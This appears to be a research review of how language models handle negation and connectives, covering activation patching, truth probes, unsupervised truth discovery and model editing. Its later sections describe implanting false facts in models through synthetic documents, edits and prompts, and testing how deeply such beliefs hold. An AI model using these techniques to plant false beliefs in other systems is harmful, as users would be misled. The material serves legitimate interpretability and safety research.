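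One example is a program that checks whether a number n is less than a secret number M. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, in which case the answer is always yes, or it could be 1,001. Testing larger numbers can't rule out a finite M, because M could always be just above the largest number tested.

The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions. The negative proof also requires perfect answers in infinitely many contexts. The logical connectives are easier, since a truth table for two claims has only four rows, but the same difficulty arises to the extent that people use "not" and "or" in ways that depend on context.

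### Learning "and" and "or" from pictures

If text gives too little information, pictures might supply the rest. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) trained five copies of a network to answer about 700,000 questions on images of coloured blocks. The networks were not told what any word meant and had to work it out by learning which answers were right.

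They tested the network on a form of question it had not seen in training, such as "Are there cubes that are purple or rubber?" The test was demanding because "or" had appeared only in counting questions, never in yes/no questions. The network did better than chance with both "and" and "or". It had no trouble when an object had neither property, where the answer is "no" for both words. It made more mistakes when an object had only one of the properties, where the answer is "no" for "and" but "yes" for "or".

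The network also began to treat "or" as exclusive. When every cube was both purple and rubber, it increasingly answered "no" to the question about "purple or rubber". Every training question used the inclusive "or", so it can't have copied this from the data. By the end of training, three of the five copies gave the exclusive answer more than half the time.

Portelance and colleagues suspected that the two words were competing, so they removed every question with "and" from the training data. The network then stopped making mistakes when only one property was present, and about 70 per cent of its answers in the ambiguous cases were inclusive. Without "or" in the data, the network also learned "and" correctly. The results for the exclusive reading varied widely between the copies of the network, and there were only five, but the change when the competing word was removed supports their explanation.

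### Memorisation, usage, size and missing grounding

The best evidence for memorisation is the difference between results on training facts and held-out facts in Kassner and colleagues' experiment. Hase and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for their model's behaviour, but the contradictory labels in their corpus could have produced many of the same errors.

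The model's size is a weaker explanation, because Wu and colleagues' model learned all three connectives with about the same number of weights (86.8 million against 83 million). Other differences between the tasks probably matter more. Wu and colleagues generated 819 million training examples, about 2,000 times the number of compound sentences in the other corpus, and their model had no facts to remember.

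Larger models trained on ordinary text have not always done better. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. That finding is now old, and several recent models of moderate size handle clearly worded negations well. Developers have changed training data and methods as well as size, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

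How people use connectives can explain failures only in models that learn from human text. People prefer to say what is the case, so "not" may be rare in training data. *Language models are not naysayers* also points out that a doctor may write "normal chest x-ray scan", which denies an abnormality without using "not". *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that people and language models can both treat the second "France" in its title as meaningful, although it is redundant under the truth table for "or". Experiments that changed the models' internal activations showed that the models tie each repeated word to its surroundings. A model that has learned such uses may fail a test based on truth tables even though it understands "or" much as people do.

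None of this applies to the artificial corpora, which have no human speakers. The network trained on pictures also shows that a model can learn an exclusive "or" without any human example of it. An exclusive reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has picked up human habits.

A lack of grounding, meaning a connection to anything outside the text, doesn't explain much either. The models of Langedijk and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues learned from symbols alone, while the network with pictures still made systematic mistakes. The successful models all had training data that tied sentences to truth, through correct solutions, statements of equality or answers about an image. The corpus of Hase and colleagues also tied sentences to truth, although some of its labels were wrong.

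These small models can show what a type of network is able to learn, but not what a large language model has learned. Wu and colleagues' formulas were unambiguous and always correct, unlike the text used to train large models. A large model also may not fail in the same way as the small ones, because its training text probably contains the combinations that Langedijk and colleagues removed. Training a large model seven times with different gaps in its data would be too expensive, so Langedijk and colleagues suggest comparing its internal workings with those of several small models to find the closest match. Researchers could also teach a large model some invented facts and ask it about compound sentences made from them, which it can't have seen before.

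## How negation and truth are represented inside a trained model

Researchers examine a large model's activations to find out what it has learned about "not", "and" and "or" from ordinary text. Every layer updates a list of activations for each token. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its neurons then transform each token's activations separately. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last position in the prompt, so "not" can change the answer only if its effect reaches that position.

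### Questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", with each question sent in a separate request. Any city except Madrid is a suitable answer to the second. The 105,048 pairs cover facts, logical reasoning and images, and express the negation as "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to the negated question, counting only pairs where it had answered the original question correctly.

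| Model | Original answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was of the right type, such as another city, in 87 to 98 per cent of cases. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied between models.

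Each model also tended to give certain replacement answers when a question was negated. If a model usually answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris", it will usually be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question collection, the model changed its answer less often when its original answer was also its most common replacement.

These questions are odd, and a reader might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately ignored whether they sounded natural. A model that repeats "Madrid" is also not necessarily incoherent, because it may still correctly give "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" a probability near 0. The experiment tests whether "not" changes which answer a model retrieves, which is only one part of coherence.

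### Tracing the effect of "not"

Activation patching shows which parts of a network carry a difference between two prompts. Researchers run the model on both prompts, save some activations from one run and insert them into the other. If the answer moves towards that of the first prompt, the inserted activations matter. Yoon and colleagues measured this movement with the gap g, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer:

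shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original)

Suppose "Paris" leads "Madrid" by 2 after the negated question and trails it by 4 after the original question. A patch that cuts the lead to 0.5 produces a shift of 1.5/6, or 25 per cent.

The main analysis used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers, and 1,540 pairs for which the model had given a suitable new answer. The effect of "not" first reached the words that specify the type of answer, here "the capital of". Patching this path in layers 8 to 11 gave a shift of 15 per cent. The effect then passed from those words to the last position, mainly in layers 22 to 25, where patching gave a shift of 22 per cent. Patching the direct path from "not" to the last position gave a shift of only about 1 per cent.

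"Not" changed the activations at the last position in nearly the same direction for every question. The average cosine similarity between a single question's change and the mean change was 0.85, where 1 means identical directions. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted the mean change in layer 24, the model returned to its original answer in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without the subtraction. Because the signal is much the same for every question, it can't specify the new answer, so later layers have to supply it.

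The evidence for a shared signal is weaker in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the signal in layer 24 had no clear effect, but subtracting it in earlier layers had one. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting it raised the share of original answers only from 1 to 12 per cent.

### How the model finds another answer

In Gemma 3 12B, the negation signal has three effects on later layers:

1. Heads that retrieve the original answer become weaker. One head in layer 31 normally gives 36 per cent of its attention to words such as "Spain". After a negation that the model handles correctly, this falls to 9 per cent.
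2. Heads that carry the type of answer become stronger. They raise the scores of cities in general, without favouring any one of them.
3. Some neurons promote particular candidates, such as "Paris". They tend to promote the same candidates even when the original answer is different.

To test these components, Yoon and colleagues reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the negation. This produced a shift of 35 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for randomly chosen components. The selected components therefore matter, but they account for only about a third of the effect of "not" on the answer.

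The mechanism explains why a model's usual replacement answers can cause errors. A person can exclude Madrid by first recalling that it is the capital of Spain. The model instead weakens "Madrid" and strengthens its usual replacements, without reliably ruling out a replacement that is itself the answer it should exclude.

### Why strongly held answers survive

When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. The layer 31 head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell only from 38 to 17 per cent. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because the difference remained across 150 questions where the model succeeded with one form of negation and failed with another. On those questions, the head's attention was 16 per cent in the failures and 8.5 per cent in the successes.

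The natural explanation is that the correction has to overcome the original answer's lead. If "not" moves the scores by 3 points, it can reverse a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5. If so, amplifying the correction should help. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer, removed the retrieval heads' contribution and doubled the effect of the selected neurons. The model then repeated its answer in only 58 per cent of those cases.

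It is unclear why some answers are so resistant. If the retrieval heads supplied the extra support, removing their contribution should have lowered the original answer's probability more in the failed cases. Yoon and colleagues found no such difference in any of the four models they examined.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute models' errors on negation to a competing process. They gave six models 648 phrases, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong continuation. The models scored the right continuation higher at least 92 per cent of the time without the negation, but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time with it. Adding "not" still moved the scores in the right direction for at least 95 per cent of the phrases, so the models were processing the word.

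According to Zhou and colleagues, attention heads in later layers override this correct processing by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". Blocking attention from one layer onwards raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. They chose the layer that worked best on the same phrases, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

They also found that models often represent a negated phrase through the alternatives it leaves open. In more than 80 per cent of cases, at least one middle layer promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Models suppressed the original concept in only about 30 per cent. The two explanations of failure are hard to separate, because a correction is too weak whenever something else outweighs it.

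### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method takes the change that "not" already causes in these scores and amplifies it:

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

The factor β is the smallest value, no lower than 1, that puts another token ahead of the original answer by as much as that answer originally led the second-ranked token. This margin is larger when the original answer was more confident.

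Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 after the original question, and 8 and 7 after the negated one, so "Madrid" still scores higher. The target scores are 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris", and "Paris" has to lead by 4, so β is 8/3. If "Paris" had started at 9, the same changes would have put it ahead by 2, and β would stay at 1. The method caps β at 20 and leaves the scores unamplified if no value works.

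Training then minimises

KL(model's probabilities after the negated question ‖ target probabilities) + 4 × change in its answers to the original question.

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The second term protects the answers to ordinary questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on factual questions from PopQA and compared the method with three standard ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specific replacement answer, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation rewards the model for preferring the replacement to the original. The last column shows variety, calculated as 100 per cent minus the share of the most common answer.

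| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other collections | Right type of answer, other collections | Variety, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 75.2% |
| Preference optimisation | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 73.6% |

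The new method reduced average performance on four general tests only from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning changed as many answers, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock replacements. When the original answer was the most common replacement, fine-tuning reduced how often the model changed it from 34 to 19 per cent.

The new method reportedly raises that figure to 40 per cent, and the figure for all other cases from 53 to 67 per cent. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the table, since no average of 40 and 67 can reach 85. The evidence that the method deals with favourite answers is therefore less clear than the evidence that it reduces repetition overall. Yoon and colleagues didn't measure the negation gap, so it is unknown whether the training makes a model more coherent.

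### Why a truth probe can be wrong about every negated sentence

Other researchers look for signs of whether a model treats a whole statement as true. They train probes on its activations, as Dies and colleagues did. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In this formula, h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. If such a probe works, w is a truth direction, meaning that true and false statements separate along it. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

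A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can misclassify almost all negated ones. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both pair Paris with the right country. A probe that has learned to detect correct pairings will rate both sentences as true. It will also rate the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 with two directions, which can be written as

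h = m + tG + tnP.

In this formula, m is an average, t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. The P term depends on the product tn, which indicates whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. This product is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Among affirmative sentences, true and false differ along G + P, and a probe trained on them will tend to learn this direction. Among negated sentences, they differ along G − P. Applied to a true negated sentence, the probe's score relative to the average is

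(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

The probe classifies negated sentences correctly if G is longer than P and gets every one wrong if P is longer. A perfect score on affirmative sentences does not show which is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones at some depths of a model and worked at others. They trained a probe in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences about cities. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones, but the probes from the middle layers worked well.

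The two directions fit this result. At layer 7, P explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and G about 10 per cent. At layer 12 they were about equal, and in the middle layers G explained more. The model seems to represent the affirmative fact first and account for "not" later. A study of only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

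### Negation, conjunction and disjunction in models of different ability

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects, such as animals and inventors, and tested them on those statements' negations. They counted a subject as a success if the probe's AUROC was above 0.5.

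| Model | Subjects where the probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, basic and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, basic and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, basic | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The trend supports their conclusion, but 0.5 is a lenient threshold. They also used only one layer per model. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. Some of the failures might disappear a few layers later.

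Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences avoids the inversion. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general truth direction fitted this way in Qwen3-32B separates true from false perfectly within each kind of sentence. Such probes don't rely on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on just the words of affirmative and negated sentences about cities, then tested them on negated sentences about Spanish translations. The classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Published probes for two Llama 2 models reached 96 and 99 per cent on the same test.

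Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the atomic statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes did better than chance on all six subjects, and clearly better with "and" than with "or" on three of them. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts about cities carried over well to conjunctions in layer 25, but not to sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

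Success on conjunctions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations might encode only how many parts of a compound claim are true (2, 1 or 0), and not the connective.

| True parts | Score | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2 | true | true |
| one | 1 | false | true |
| none | 0 | false | false |

Every true conjunction scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for disjunctions, so the AUROC would be 1 in both tests even though "A and B" and "A or B" always get the same score. A better test would mix both connectives and include many pairs with exactly one true part, where the right answer depends on the connective.

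### Searching for truth with the complement rule

Ordinary probes need sentences that someone has already labelled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a rule of coherence, p(A) = 1 − p(not A). Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
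2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, using the loss that Hess and Levine discuss: the squared negation gap plus the square of the smaller probability, averaged over all questions.

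The second term penalizes assigning 0.5 to everything. For a new question, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's did not fall.

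The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because swapping all the answers leaves the negation gap unchanged. Burns and colleagues note that conjunctions could in principle identify the sides. Joining a true claim to a false one always produces a false conjunction, so the side where these conjunctions fall must be "false". In their experiments, they reported whichever labelling was more accurate.

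A more serious objection is that many features other than truth satisfy the same rule, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe is perfectly coherent and its loss is 0, even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

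A linear probe can't detect every such property, so what it finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of them learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect that opinion.

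The complement rule also probably contributes little to the method's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term of the loss on its own. On five datasets where the full method was 87 to 100 per cent accurate, the second term alone gave 81 to 100 per cent and the negation gap alone only 60 to 70 per cent.

Schouten and Bloem explain that if activations hardly vary along a direction, the probe gives probabilities near 0.5 for everything, so a small negation gap along that direction means little. The second term pulls the probe towards directions with more variation, and truth is often one of these because the paired sentences differ in little else. They therefore look for directions where the negation gap is small relative to the total variation. This approach matched the accuracy of the original method, and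 the result no longer depended on the probe's random starting weights.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with six models' own true/false answers on 748 pairs of negated statements about geography. Each model had a base version, with pretraining only, and a version with further training. In all six base versions, a probe trained on labeled negated statements perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones at the last position of the prompt.

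The answers were often much worse. The base version of OLMo 2 7B ranked the statements with the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.71. Apertus 1.5 8B scored about 0.27, so it tended to rate false statements above true ones. Both models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, although they could tell true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. They would probably reject both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia", and so have a large negation gap despite having the information they needed. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised their scores to about 0.99 and 1. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered perfectly.

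Laubrock inserted activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base version, only at the tokens of the statement. In layer 12, this produced 82 per cent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement, not only how it uses that information. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer.

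A probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly even if the model doesn't use that information or its degrees of belief are incoherent. The probe learns from labels which activations to combine, and the model may never combine them that way. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6 would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores for a claim and its negation would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

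These results suggest a possible reason why Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities were much more coherent than its first-token ones in the tests by Li and colleagues. The model may represent the negated statements correctly but lose some of that information when it has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. Their tests measured only its outputs, so checking this would require probes trained on the same 480 pairs.

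## Whether a newly taught fact carries over to its negation and to true/false questions

Hase and colleagues found that editing a small model to change its completions about a fact often left its true/false answers about that fact unchanged. Later studies ran similar tests on models about a hundred times larger, and their results depend heavily on how the model was given the new fact.

### How locate-then-edit methods work

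The most common methods for editing a single fact first locate the place in the network that most affects the answer, then change the weights there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, illustrate this with the actress Danielle Darrieux. An unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should make it answer "English". The steps are as follows:

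1. Find the decisive token, the one whose activations affect the answer most. It is usually the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux".
2. Find the decisive layer, where a change to those activations moves the answer most effectively. Causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, identifies both the token and the layer.
3. Adjust the layer's output at "Darrieux" in small steps until the model continues the sentence with "English". Call the resulting list of activations m.
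4. Change the layer's weights W so that they produce m without help.

If k is the layer's input at "Darrieux", the last step looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ + λ × Σ_j ‖(W + Δ)k_j − m_j‖.

The sum covers a sample of other text, where k_j is the layer's input and m_j is its current output. The number λ sets how strongly the method preserves those outputs.

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore receives the same k and produces the same m in both cases. The word "not" can make a difference only at tokens after "Darrieux".

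### Editing and testing with "is" and "is not"

Liu and colleagues tested nine of these methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, once with affirmative sentences ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and once with negated ones ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English"). They tested each version with both "is" and "is not" and counted how often the model produced exactly the target word, here "English". If an edit changes a model's beliefs, the target should appear when the edit and the test are both affirmative or both negated, and rarely otherwise.

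The table shows the percentages for MEMIT. The last column comes from a separate test with true/false questions.

| Model and dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is", true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-Counterfact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
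| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen, Multi-Counterfact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |

After learning that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, a model will often complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Teaching the model that her mother language is not English often has the same effect as teaching it that it is English. The other methods gave similar results. On Multi-Counterfact, the nine edited versions of Llama produced the target in 96 to 98 per cent of matching cases and 67 to 86 per cent of mismatched ones.

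Liu and colleagues conclude that "is" and "is not" make little difference, either when editing or when testing. This fits the ZsRE results, where testing with "is not" reduced how often Llama gave the target by only 7 to 11 points. It fits Multi-Counterfact less well, where the drop was 20 to 31 points. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama rarely gave the target after "is not". Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets and that wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but their table shows the reverse for this test.

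Wiki-Counterfact looks less like an exception on a second measure, which compares only the probabilities the model gives to the target and the old answer. After "is not", a model that believes Darrieux's mother language is English should prefer the old answer, "French", to the target, "English". On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited versions of Llama preferred the target in 76 to 81 per cent of such cases. In those cases the edits had made the right answer less likely than the wrong one, even where the model wrote something else.

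### The drop on true/false questions

For the true/false test, Liu and colleagues told the models to act as strict fact-checkers and judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", all of which were true according to the edits. Qwen edited with MEMIT produced the new answer in 93 per cent of Multi-Counterfact completions but judged only 37 per cent of the matching statements true.

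The second figure exaggerates the gap because it leaves out every statement that the model judged true both before and after the edit. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 statements both before and after editing, and editing leads it to accept 40 of the other 80. It now accepts 60 per cent of the statements, but its reported score is 40/80, or 50 per cent. The distortion is probably modest, because most of the new facts are false and an unedited model should reject them.

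Some of the drop may also come from the change of format, because the edits used plain sentences and the test used a chat format. A model told to be strict may reject even some facts that it learned in the ordinary way, and Liu and colleagues didn't check how often this happens. In 5 of the 72 combinations of model, method and dataset, the true/false score was higher than the completion score. But most of the gaps are large, and they are consistent with the true/false gap that Hase and colleagues found in the small model with only one edit at a time.

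### Do edits work through shortcuts?

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Editing is likewise a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. It trains the model to produce "English" and includes no case where "English" would be wrong. The model could therefore learn a crude link between "Darrieux" and "English" that applies regardless of what the sentence means.

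The best evidence for this comes from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They edited one property of a subject with MEMIT and then asked about a different property of the same subject. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the edit's target to the right answer in 73 per cent of cases, up from 2 per cent before the edit. When they asked about the same property of another subject, the figure rose only from 10 to 18 per cent. Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results. The questions did not contain the word "not", so confusion about that word can't explain the errors.

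Some of the failures that Liu and colleagues attribute to editing were probably there before, since unedited models also make mistakes with negation. Liu and colleagues didn't test unedited models on negated sentences, so we don't know how often they would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, though, an unedited Llama 3.1 8B repeated its original answer to 71 per cent of negated questions, about the same rate as the edited Llama 3 on Multi-Counterfact. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* also reports frequent errors in unedited older chat models such as Llama 2. According to *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), teaching models 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit only slightly improved their results on negated text.

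The strength of an edit could also matter. Most locate-then-edit methods search for m with a learning rate of 0.5, so they adjust the activations in large steps. Ye and colleagues found that this produces activations far outside the model's normal range. When they changed only the rate, reducing it to 0.01, MEMIT spread the target to unrelated questions less than MEMIT-LTI did, a method designed to prevent this spread. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that an extreme m would be hard to negate because "not" has to overcome the lead of the answer it should exclude. If so, part of the failure comes from a setting that editors can change, and gentler edits should respond better to "not", though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

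Damage from earlier edits may also have added to the errors, since each model in Liu and colleagues' experiment had received 2,000 edits by the end. Repeating the four-way test after a single edit, with an unedited model for comparison, would help to separate these causes.

### Why one sentence is too little

Ye and colleagues give a general reason why an edit may not affect related sentences. Training on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" determines only the probabilities of the words in that sentence. Many different sets of weights achieve the same training loss, but one might give "True" a probability of 0.95 when the model is asked about the sentence, and another 0.05. Which weights training produces depends on the model's earlier training and on details of the method, such as the learning rate.

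One remedy is to train on more of the sentences that should change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact is true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model then came up with types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

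### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They tested three aspects of it:

- Generality: does the model use the fact when the question doesn't mention it? The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: does the model keep the belief under pressure? They told it that its recent training contained something false, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
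- Internal representation: do the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements?

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared the documents with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting did about as well as the documents on the tests of generality, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Beliefs from the documents, except some of the most implausible, survived most challenges. In a separate experiment with six facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to how often Qwen3-32B kept them.

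Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the new fact and the one it replaced. After the model was trained on the documents, the probes usually classified the new fact as true and the old one as false. Prompting the model had the same effect, so this result doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the belief when challenged.

A stricter test, run on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, used probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. Each probe's training data left out the subject it was tested on. The table shows the results for document training.

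| Kind of fact | Example | Did the probes detect it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | never |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

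The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probes may have picked up traces of this style, so their results don't prove that the model disbelieved what it was taught.

The gravity example resembles the true/false gap. After training on the documents, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated this law, it identified the law as false. This mismatch remained even with 20 million tokens of training text.

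### What makes the documents work

The variety of documents mattered more than their apparent authority. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts generated them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved answers about its consequences. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

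A belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. For one obvious falsehood, 80 per cent of answers agreed with it after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50 per cent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is limited because locate-then-edit methods work best with a short subject and a short answer, and Slocum and colleagues had to divide each story into many such pairs. A short version like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment, while a longer one adds irrelevant context to the activations at the decisive token. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each claim did not reliably help. The result is good evidence that these methods can't implant a story, but weaker evidence about whether they can implant a simple fact like someone's native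 language.

The documents also state some of the fact's consequences, so the tests of generality may partly measure recall. Slocum and colleagues did not measure the negation gap or ask for the probability of an explicit negation. The model usually accepted the new fact and rejected the old one, which is indirect evidence that the new belief carries over to negated sentences.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

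Document training requires a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and then gave it facts it had not seen in training.

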